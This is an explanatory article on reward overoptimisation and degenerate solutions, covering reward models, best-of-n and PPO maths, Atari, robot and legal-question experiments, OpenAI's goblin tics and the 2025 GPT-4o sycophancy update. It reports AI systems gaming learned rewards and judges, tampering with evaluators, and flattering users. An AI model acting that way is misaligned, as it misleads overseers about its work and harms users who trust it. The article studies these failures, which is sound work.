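# Degenerate solutions from optimising learned rewards and losses

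## What does it mean to optimise a learned reward?

Many machine-learning systems improve by optimising a score. The system produces an output, a scoring function assigns it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that later outputs score higher. People write some scoring functions by hand, like the points in a video game. Others are neural networks trained on human judgements or measurements. Every trained network makes errors, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will also find outputs that the network scores too highly. An output that scores well because of these errors, and has little real value, is a degenerate solution.

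The true objective is what the designers want, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. It is usually too resource-intensive or too vague to compute during training, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for it. The policy is the model being optimised, which one can picture as a probability distribution over outputs. The reference policy is the same model before optimisation.

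### Why designers learn a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function would capture "clean". A rough formula often produces behaviour that maximises the formula but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrations don't always help either, because a person can't easily demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body.

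However, people can recognise a good attempt. Grading every attempt would take them far too long, since these training runs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network on people's judgements of a small sample of attempts and used its scores for the rest. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds a pair. The agents learned Atari games and simulated walking with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

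Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted good summaries of Reddit posts. The standard automatic metric, ROUGE, measures overlap with a human-written summary and tracks quality poorly. So the researchers collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries and used them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output is.

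### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and five points 99.3%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

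Stiennon and colleagues built the network from a language model they had already fine-tuned on summaries, adding a layer that outputs a single number. For each pair in the data, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the human's choice. If the preferred summary scores two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises its score relative to the rejected summary's.

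The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary (Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero). The data constrain the scores only for the kinds of output that appear in the pairs. The network still returns a score for any other kind of output, but without human judgements of that kind of output to base it on.

The model also simplifies human preferences, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes it as a widely used approximation. The model puts all outputs on one scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also falsely implies that raters almost never err when the gap in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Raters also disagree with each other. In the summarisation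 project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The reward model approximates the raters' judgements, which in turn approximate the true objective, what the designers want. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

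A reward model is one kind of learned loss, a trained network whose output is the quantity to optimise. Another is a discriminator, which tells real data from generated data, and an image generator can train to raise its "real" score. The discriminator often keeps training alongside the generator, whereas a reward model usually stays frozen while the policy trains. A chemist can fit a property predictor to compounds measured in a laboratory, then search for molecules with a high predicted value. A judge model is a language model that grades another model's answers, and developers can use its grades for selection or training. In all these cases, the score is reliable only near the data behind it, and the search can move away from that data.

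### Best-of-n and the KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them all with the learned reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. This takes n times as much computing per answer, but it competes well with more elaborate methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, the best-of-64 version beat the version trained by reinforcement learning.

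Choosing the best of n changes the distribution of outputs, and researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π_ref it is the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Restricting the reference policy to a subset of its outputs gives a divergence of minus the log of that subset's probability, so keeping only the top tenth gives log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

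Best-of-10 costs a little less than that, because all ten draws sometimes miss the top tenth. The exact figure takes a few lines. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For a single draw u is uniform between 0 and 1, and for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n. Hence

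KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 this gives 2.303 − 0.900 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats. Taking a hundred times as many samples adds about 4.5 nats, and reaching 10 nats would require n of around 60,000.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote, and many later papers used it as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, its value when the better output comes up every time. The derivation above assumed that no output turns up twice. Beirami and colleagues bound the resulting error by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the likeliest output.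 At n = 1,000, the error is at most about 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a hundred million. That condition is plausible for a paragraph of text but false for the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Reinforcement learning

To optimise further than is practical with best-of-n, designers change the policy itself. They commonly use policy-gradient methods, the best known of which is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced. Roughly, in each round of PPO on a language model, the policy generates a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, which is subtracted from the actual score to give the advantage. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The next round samples from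 the updated policy.

A large update can make a policy much worse, so PPO limits each one. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

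However, the band restrains the policy only relative to its recent version, not the reference policy. Over many rounds, small permitted steps can add up to any distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Many systems therefore add a second restraint. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of log(π/π_ref) from each reward, which penalises drift from the starting model. They wanted to prevent the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

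Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a given gain in score, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Within one method, it is a fair gauge of the amount of optimisation.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, because its relation to national income and inflation had looked stable. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) traces the British case to a 1970 paper in which Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett found the relation fairly steady. By 1975 it had broken down in many countries, most visibly for whichever measure of money the authorities had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past statistics "will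 tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

An account on an unsigned blog page, *Goodhart's law* (2018), written in the first person as Goodhart, describes the remark as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

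For a learned reward, the regularity is the agreement between the reward model's scores and human judgement on ordinary outputs, and the pressure is optimisation. The parallel is imperfect because banks and borrowers change their behaviour when a government sets a target, whereas a frozen reward model stays the same. The agreement fails because the optimiser moves to outputs where the scores and human judgement never agreed. Moderate optimisation usually improves true quality before heavier optimisation damages it. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" for the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls.

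### Longer is better: an invented example

Suppose raters compare answers of 50 to 200 words. Within that range, longer answers tend to contain more of what the reader needs, so raters prefer them. The reward model learns to give 0.02 points per word. A 200-word answer then scores 4 and a 100-word answer scores 2, so the model predicts that raters will choose the longer one 88% of the time. If they do, the reward model will look excellent on new pairs from the same range.

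Suppose true quality, on the same scale, matches the rule up to 200 words and then falls by 0.002 points for each additional word, as answers become padded. The reference policy's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 30.

Best-of-10 picks answers averaging about 166 words, and best-of-1,000 about 217. Both are real improvements, although 217 words is just past the edge of the data and loses a trivial amount of quality. Best-of-n cannot go much further, because it only selects among answers sampled from the reference policy, and a 2,000-word answer is more than 60 standard deviations above that policy's mean length.

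Reinforcement learning has no such anchor unless designers add one. In the first batch, the 150-word answers beat the 90-word answers, so the update makes longer answers more likely. The next batch is a little longer, and its longer answers win again. After enough rounds, the answers reach the software's length limit, say 2,000 words. The reward model now gives them 40 points, ten times the score of the best answer in its training data. True quality has dropped to 0.4, the same as a 20-word answer, and 97% of readers would prefer the 200-word version.

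Real reward models have milder forms of this slope. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small improvements to summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the improvement lengthened the summary, the model scored the new version higher about as often as human judges preferred it (89%). When the improvement shortened the summary, the model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 66% according to its appendix, compared with 76% for humans.

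### Three failures that people confuse

Overfitting the preference data is a fault in the reward model, and it can occur before any policy trains against that model. In the example, the network might memorise which answers won, including their typing errors. Its accuracy would then rise on the training pairs and fall on new pairs of 50-to-200-word answers. Christiano and colleagues used standard machine-learning defences against this, setting aside more than a third of the comparisons for validation and tuning the regularisation to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

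Overoptimising the finished reward model produced the 2,000-word answers, even though that model had passed its test on fresh pairs. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation by calling it a problem of measurement, not generalisation. This is slightly too neat, because the reward model in the example does fail to generalise from 200 words to 2,000. Held-out pairs from the old range cannot reveal that failure, so someone has to look at what the trained policy writes.

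A policy can also stall at a poor local optimum, where training stops although better solutions exist. Suppose the policy had collapsed early onto near-identical answers of 120 words. All would score about 2.4, so every advantage would be close to zero and the updates would barely change the policy, even though the reward model would give 4 points to a 200-word answer that readers would also prefer. Schulman and colleagues allow for an entropy bonus in PPO, a small reward for varied output, to encourage exploration.

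A stalled run needs a wider search or stronger optimisation of the reward, but an overoptimised run has already had too much of both. A better optimiser would only have reached the 2,000 words sooner.

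## What do the degenerate solutions look like?

The 2,000-word answers were an invented example, but researchers have recorded many real degenerate solutions while training game-playing agents, robots and language models. A few forms recur. Training can push a surface feature of good work to an extreme, produce outputs that contain no answer, reduce a varied policy to one repeated behaviour, or produce behaviour that is scored as a success even though the task is not done. A single run often shows more than one of these forms.

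To recognise a degenerate solution, researchers need a measurement that was not used in training. Atari games make this easy because they keep score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on a learned reward, and then check how many points it won.

### Atari agents with incomplete rewards

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons between clips at the start of training, rather than throughout it as they normally did. A program supplied the 5,500 preferences by choosing the clip that earned more reward in the game, so human error played no part. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

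According to the researchers, the agent meets different situations as it improves, so the early clips capture only part of the true reward. An untrained agent misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so its clips presumably show many misses and few points won. A reward model fitted to those clips gives an endless rally close to the highest reward.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran a larger test on nine games. They trained a reward model alongside an agent, using up to 6,800 preference labels and recordings of expert play. They blacked out the on-screen score so that the network could not read it. After a successful run, they froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

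The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, although one would expect it to learn faster because its reward model was complete before it started. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its game score collapsed while the predicted reward climbed.

An agent can score badly without exploiting the reward model, either because the model fits its data poorly or because the agent fails to earn the predicted reward. The climbing predicted reward rules out a failure to earn it, and poor fit is unlikely. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and true reward on the play of successfully trained agents. For models trained on the program's preferences, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. But that comparison covered only the situations those agents had reached,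 and a new agent can reach others.

Training on labels from people produced a different failure. The raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, apparently to encourage that exploration. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Agents did clearly worse with human labels than with the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the raters also penalised dying, which the game's own score does not. The reward model may have accurately learned judgements that were themselves a poor guide to the game.

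Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, raters could mark down an exploit once it became common. Even then, the game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

### Surface features taken to extremes

Reward models for text can give high scores to features that are easy to add to any answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept producing apologies, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed. The paper gives no numbers for this case, so it doesn't show how often the failure happens. Apologies presumably appeared in the training data alongside something raters valued, such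 as a correction or a polite refusal, but a policy can add an apology without either.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the policy's answers to 100 prompts by hand, picking eight exploitative and eight normal answers for each prompt. They then compared the answers' activations in the last layer of the policy's network. On their similarity scale, exploitative answers averaged 0.67 with each other and normal answers averaged 0.75, but the average across the two groups was only 0.45. The exploitative answers therefore resembled each other more than they resembled normal answers to the same prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents exploitation as such, because answers full of stock phrases would look alike by almost any measure.

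Longer answers are a milder and better-measured example. The same paper reports standard training runs of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against a public learned reward model. In one run, the average answer on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 became 47% longer, and the model's win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.4%. With a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose only from 15.5% to 21.4%, so a little under half of the apparent gain disappeared. The score on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, slipped from 6.4 to 6.3. The answers probably did improve, so they were not degenerate, but the raw win rate overstated the improvement and would have given someone relying on it little reason to stop the run.

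A model that improves with some optimisation can get worse with more. In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues deliberately kept optimising one policy against its reward model until people liked its summaries less than the starting model's.

The same thing can happen without changing a network's weights. Developers often improve a system by rewriting its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task, and keeping the versions a judge model grades highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that had to identify defects and explain its reasoning. One revised prompt raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had introduced the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

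The evidence is thin, because Wahi mentions the case only briefly and takes it from a separate paper by the same author. Still, the case is a clear example of an output that became no worse while the proxy improved by 57 percentage points. Wahi also points out that the optimiser can exploit the judge's weakness without representing it, by keeping whatever scores highest.

### Outputs with no answer

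A fixed reward formula can produce similar failures, which are easier to analyse because one can calculate exactly what the formula rewarded. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same question instead of training a value function.

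Their formula counted citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). It measured each count in standard deviations above or below the original model's average, capped at three. It gave no reward for a correct answer, although the model was instructed to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

Sahoo and Shenk then tested the model on 320 other questions:

| | Before training | After training |
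|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell on all 16 question types, reaching zero on nine. The model had scored at about chance before training, so the drop came mainly from missing answer lines.

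Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and argue that it is the best response to the formula. Their proof assumes that a response can be equally long and full of citations whether or not it ends with an answer. But on that assumption, the formula gives a long response the same score with or without the answer line. This means the formula didn't reward keeping the line, but it doesn't explain why the line disappeared.

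The length limit explains this. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, but the formula kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 over the second half, and finished at exactly 256. The answer had to come last, so the software would have cut it off.

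Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate a learned tendency to avoid answering from this truncation. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two. Until someone does that, truncation is the simpler explanation, and the evidence is too weak to say that the model "learned to abstain". The experiment also used only one training run.

It is also unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but the second figure is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one correct answer out of five.

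During training, the researchers logged a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, the original model would average 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 and the trained model about 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03. This change is small even though the number of correct answers fell by 86%, because missing answers removed the penalties for wrong answers along with the credit for right ones. Someone watching only this average, and not the number of correct answers, could easily have concluded that training had done no harm.

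A score the researchers designed to detect lawyerly style was no better, because it depended almost entirely on length. Once the responses reached the length limit, nearly all scored close to the maximum.

### Loss of variety

The legal responses also became more alike. The paper's confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of response length fell from about 61 words to 24. Sahoo and Shenk's software found 12 case names in the 84 responses they checked for citations, and five of them were *Boxx v. Long*. All 12 passed a check for whether they looked like case names, but this is little evidence that the cases exist, and the software sometimes shortened real names.

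Optimising any single score should cause some loss of variety. Without a restraint, the policy with the highest average score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output for each prompt, or divides it among outputs that tie, even if the reward is perfect. A proxy that ignores the prompt makes the problem worse, because the same output is best for every prompt. The legal formula doesn't depend on the question, so one long text full of citations would score equally well for every question.

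Learned rewards can have a related problem late in training. Huang and colleagues note that a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike as training proceeds, and that the reward model often gives them nearly identical scores. Narrow output alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because a stalled policy, like the invented one that wrote only 120-word answers, can also produce it. In Pong, the agent's failure to win points showed that the repeated rally was a bad solution.

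### Appearance without substance

A learned reward that works from camera images can give high scores to a robot that performs the right action on the wrong object. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often training makes this more common. In its main task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm, with the upper drawer already partly open.

The learned reward was Robometer, a network that takes eight frames from an attempt and estimates the probability that the attempt succeeded. The policy was a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of movements. Luo and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each.

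To find out what the robot had really done, they read the positions of the drawers from the simulator, which the reward model could not see. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer by more than another 20 mm and failed to open the middle one. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes after training depended on the reward:

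| Reward | Learned or fixed | Success, percentage points | Wrong-object failures, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | Learned | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second visual reward model | Learned | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's check that the task is complete | Fixed | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policy, task and training method were the same in each case, so the difference must come from the reward. The 1.6-point increase with the simulator's check is well within the margin of error.

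The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. Policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong one in 24.2%, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's check. The 14-point gap between the trained policies has a wide 95% interval (about 4 to 25 points), but it is consistent with the simulation results.

This failure is hard to notice because the robot also got better at its task. It isn't overoptimisation by the definition used here, since the true success rate rose. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work on language models and image diffusion models looked for a decline in a held-out measure of quality, and that this test would miss the problem. Whether the trained robot is more useful depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If that is worse than doing nothing, a 10-point gain in success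 might not be worth it.

The usual test of the reward model's accuracy would not have revealed the fault either. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong-object failure, where chance would give 50%. Most failures in the test were attempts in which the robot achieved very little. Calculating from the proportions of each kind, Robometer ranked successes above these other failures about 91% of the time, which raised the overall figure.

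A simplified calculation shows why successes and wrong-object failures increase together. Suppose training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by the exponential of its score, then rescales the total to 100%. (This is the exact solution when designers subtract a KL penalty from the reward and the score is the reward divided by the penalty's weight.) Let successes and wrong-object failures both score one point, and let all other failures score zero. The starting shares of 17.2%, 14.1% and 68.7% then become 30.4%, 24.9% and 44.7%. The measured shares after training on Robometer were 27.4% successes and 25.0% wrong-object failures. The scores are invented, so the close match is partly luck, but the calculation shows that opening the wrong drawer can become more common even if the reward model doesn't score it above success, as long as it scores higher than the outcomes it replaces.

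Luo and colleagues tested this explanation by making a prediction before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaced stacking the red cube. They predicted that Robometer would encourage the wrong choice in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

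They also changed the images that Robometer scored. They re-rendered each attempt with every object that the instruction did not name in its original position, so the upper drawer no longer appeared to move. With this change, training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. This is strong evidence that Robometer had been rewarding movement of the wrong drawer.

### Sorting the cases

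The experiments differ in what they optimised and in how anyone discovered the failure:

| Case | Score optimised | Learned or fixed | Main form | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Pong | Reward model trained on early play | Learned | Loss of variety | Game score |
| Ibarz and colleagues, three Atari games | Frozen reward model | Learned | High predicted reward with poor play | Game score |
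| Huang and colleagues, apologies | Reward model for text | Learned | Extreme surface feature | Collapse of the training run |
| Wahi, prompt revision | Judge model's pass rate | Learned | Extreme surface feature | Precision at finding defects |
| Sahoo and Shenk, legal questions | Citations, jargon and length | Fixed | No answer | Known correct answers |
| Luo and colleagues, drawers and cubes | Visual reward model | Learned | Appearance without substance | Simulator's record of objects |

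Degenerate solutions can't always be sorted cleanly by appearance, because the same output can fit several descriptions. For example, the judge's preferred vocabulary is a surface feature, and it also makes an explanation seem more substantial than it is.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the part of the system that the policy exploits. It describes four classes: exploiting surface features, such as length and flattery; taking shortcuts in reasoning, such as inventing an argument that leads to an acceptable answer; exploiting the judge or reward model; and tampering with tests, tools or cameras. The survey presents these as a progression in which policies move from surface features towards manipulating the evaluator and its surroundings as they become more capable and optimisation becomes more intense.

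The distinction between a flawed score and a compromised test environment is useful because the remedies differ. The progression fits the experiments above less well. An apology that raises a reward model's score exploits both a surface feature and a blind spot in the evaluator. The drawer policy also exploited a blind spot in its evaluator, but it was a small network that controlled one robot arm and couldn't reason about how its attempts were scored. It also didn't need to discover a new strategy, because it was already opening the wrong drawer in about one in seven attempts before training, and the learned reward made that mistake more frequent.

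## Has this happened in products people use?

Most of the cases so far come from experiments, where researchers could check what the system had really done. Outsiders can rarely do that with a commercial product, but OpenAI has traced two faults in its chatbot, ChatGPT, to the rewards it used in training. In one, its models kept mentioning goblins. In the other, an update made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

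### The goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff then checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

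A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, especially to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third of the mentions came in responses to users who had not asked for a nerdy style.

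The system prompt explained part of the pattern. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI looked at answers its models had generated during reinforcement learning. It compared how each reward scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

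That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. If creature words had no effect on the reward, answers containing them would presumably still score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. The comparison also holds the task constant but not the style. If playful answers mention goblins more often and also score better, this pattern could appear even if the reward gives no credit for goblins. The policy would learn to mention them more often either way, since each update raises the probability of all the tokens in a high-scoring answer.

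OpenAI doesn't explain how it computed the Nerdy reward. It was probably a learned score, such as a judge model's grade, because a hand-written formula could hardly measure playfulness.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions had doubled from 10% to 20% of Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of other answers. The habit could therefore spread to other answers while remaining heavily concentrated in Nerdy ones.

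OpenAI also describes a loop that can carry such a habit from one round of training to the next:

1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers contain a goblin.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more likely, so the policy mentions goblins more often.
4. Developers reuse some of the policy's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example text.
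5. The fine-tuned model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

The fourth step matters because supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the reward. It raises the probability of everything in an example, including a goblin, even if developers chose the example for its clear explanation. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

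The search found examples of the habit in the next model's training data. It doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's behaviour came from those examples, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison training run without them.

An outside experiment makes the fourth step more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, keeping the system prompt the same throughout each training run, and then tested them with other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When it was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, with a rate 62 percentage points above the average under other prompts.

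Earlier training changed this. In some runs, Zhao and colleagues first taught the habit with no system prompt and then taught it again with a specific one. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific prompts:

| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
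| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a specific prompt barely affected answers under other prompts when done on its own, but after the first round, the same training added about 22 points to the rate under other prompts. If a company reused goblin answers as training examples with an ordinary prompt or none, the habit would therefore probably spread widely, and later training on one personality might spread it further.

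These results are compatible with OpenAI's, but the experiment doesn't replicate what happened there, because the models were far smaller, every training example contained a goblin, and no reward was involved. In the first row, goblins were about 160 times as common under the trained prompt as elsewhere, and a rate of 0.4% can still be a large relative increase if the model almost never mentioned goblins before.

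### Why the fixes came late

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing those words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

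Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It was too late to change the training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), people found this line after the model's release and talked about it so much that OpenAI apparently felt it had to explain.

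An instruction of this kind suppresses the words but leaves the learned tendency in the network. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction. The company gave no figures for a model trained from the start on the filtered data, so its account doesn't show whether the filtering worked.

The habit also went unnoticed because it didn't lower any test score. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was repetition across many conversations, which a reward cannot measure when it scores one answer at a time.

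### The flattering update

The earlier case was more serious. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In an exchange that Lambert reproduces, a user said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this incredibly powerful.

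OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second post, it explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

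An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the original rewards give an honest answer 0.3 points more than a flattering one, and two separate changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the honest answer 0.1 points ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. OpenAI has published neither the reward weights nor a test of the update with the thumbs reward removed. It says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

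### What the tests missed

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from the evaluations and user trial. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

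Another weakness of the user trial as a check was that OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval should score well on those ratings. Side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, which OpenAI also considers, can have the same bias.

Later research suggests that users are poor judges of this fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises three experiments that Cheng and colleagues ran with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

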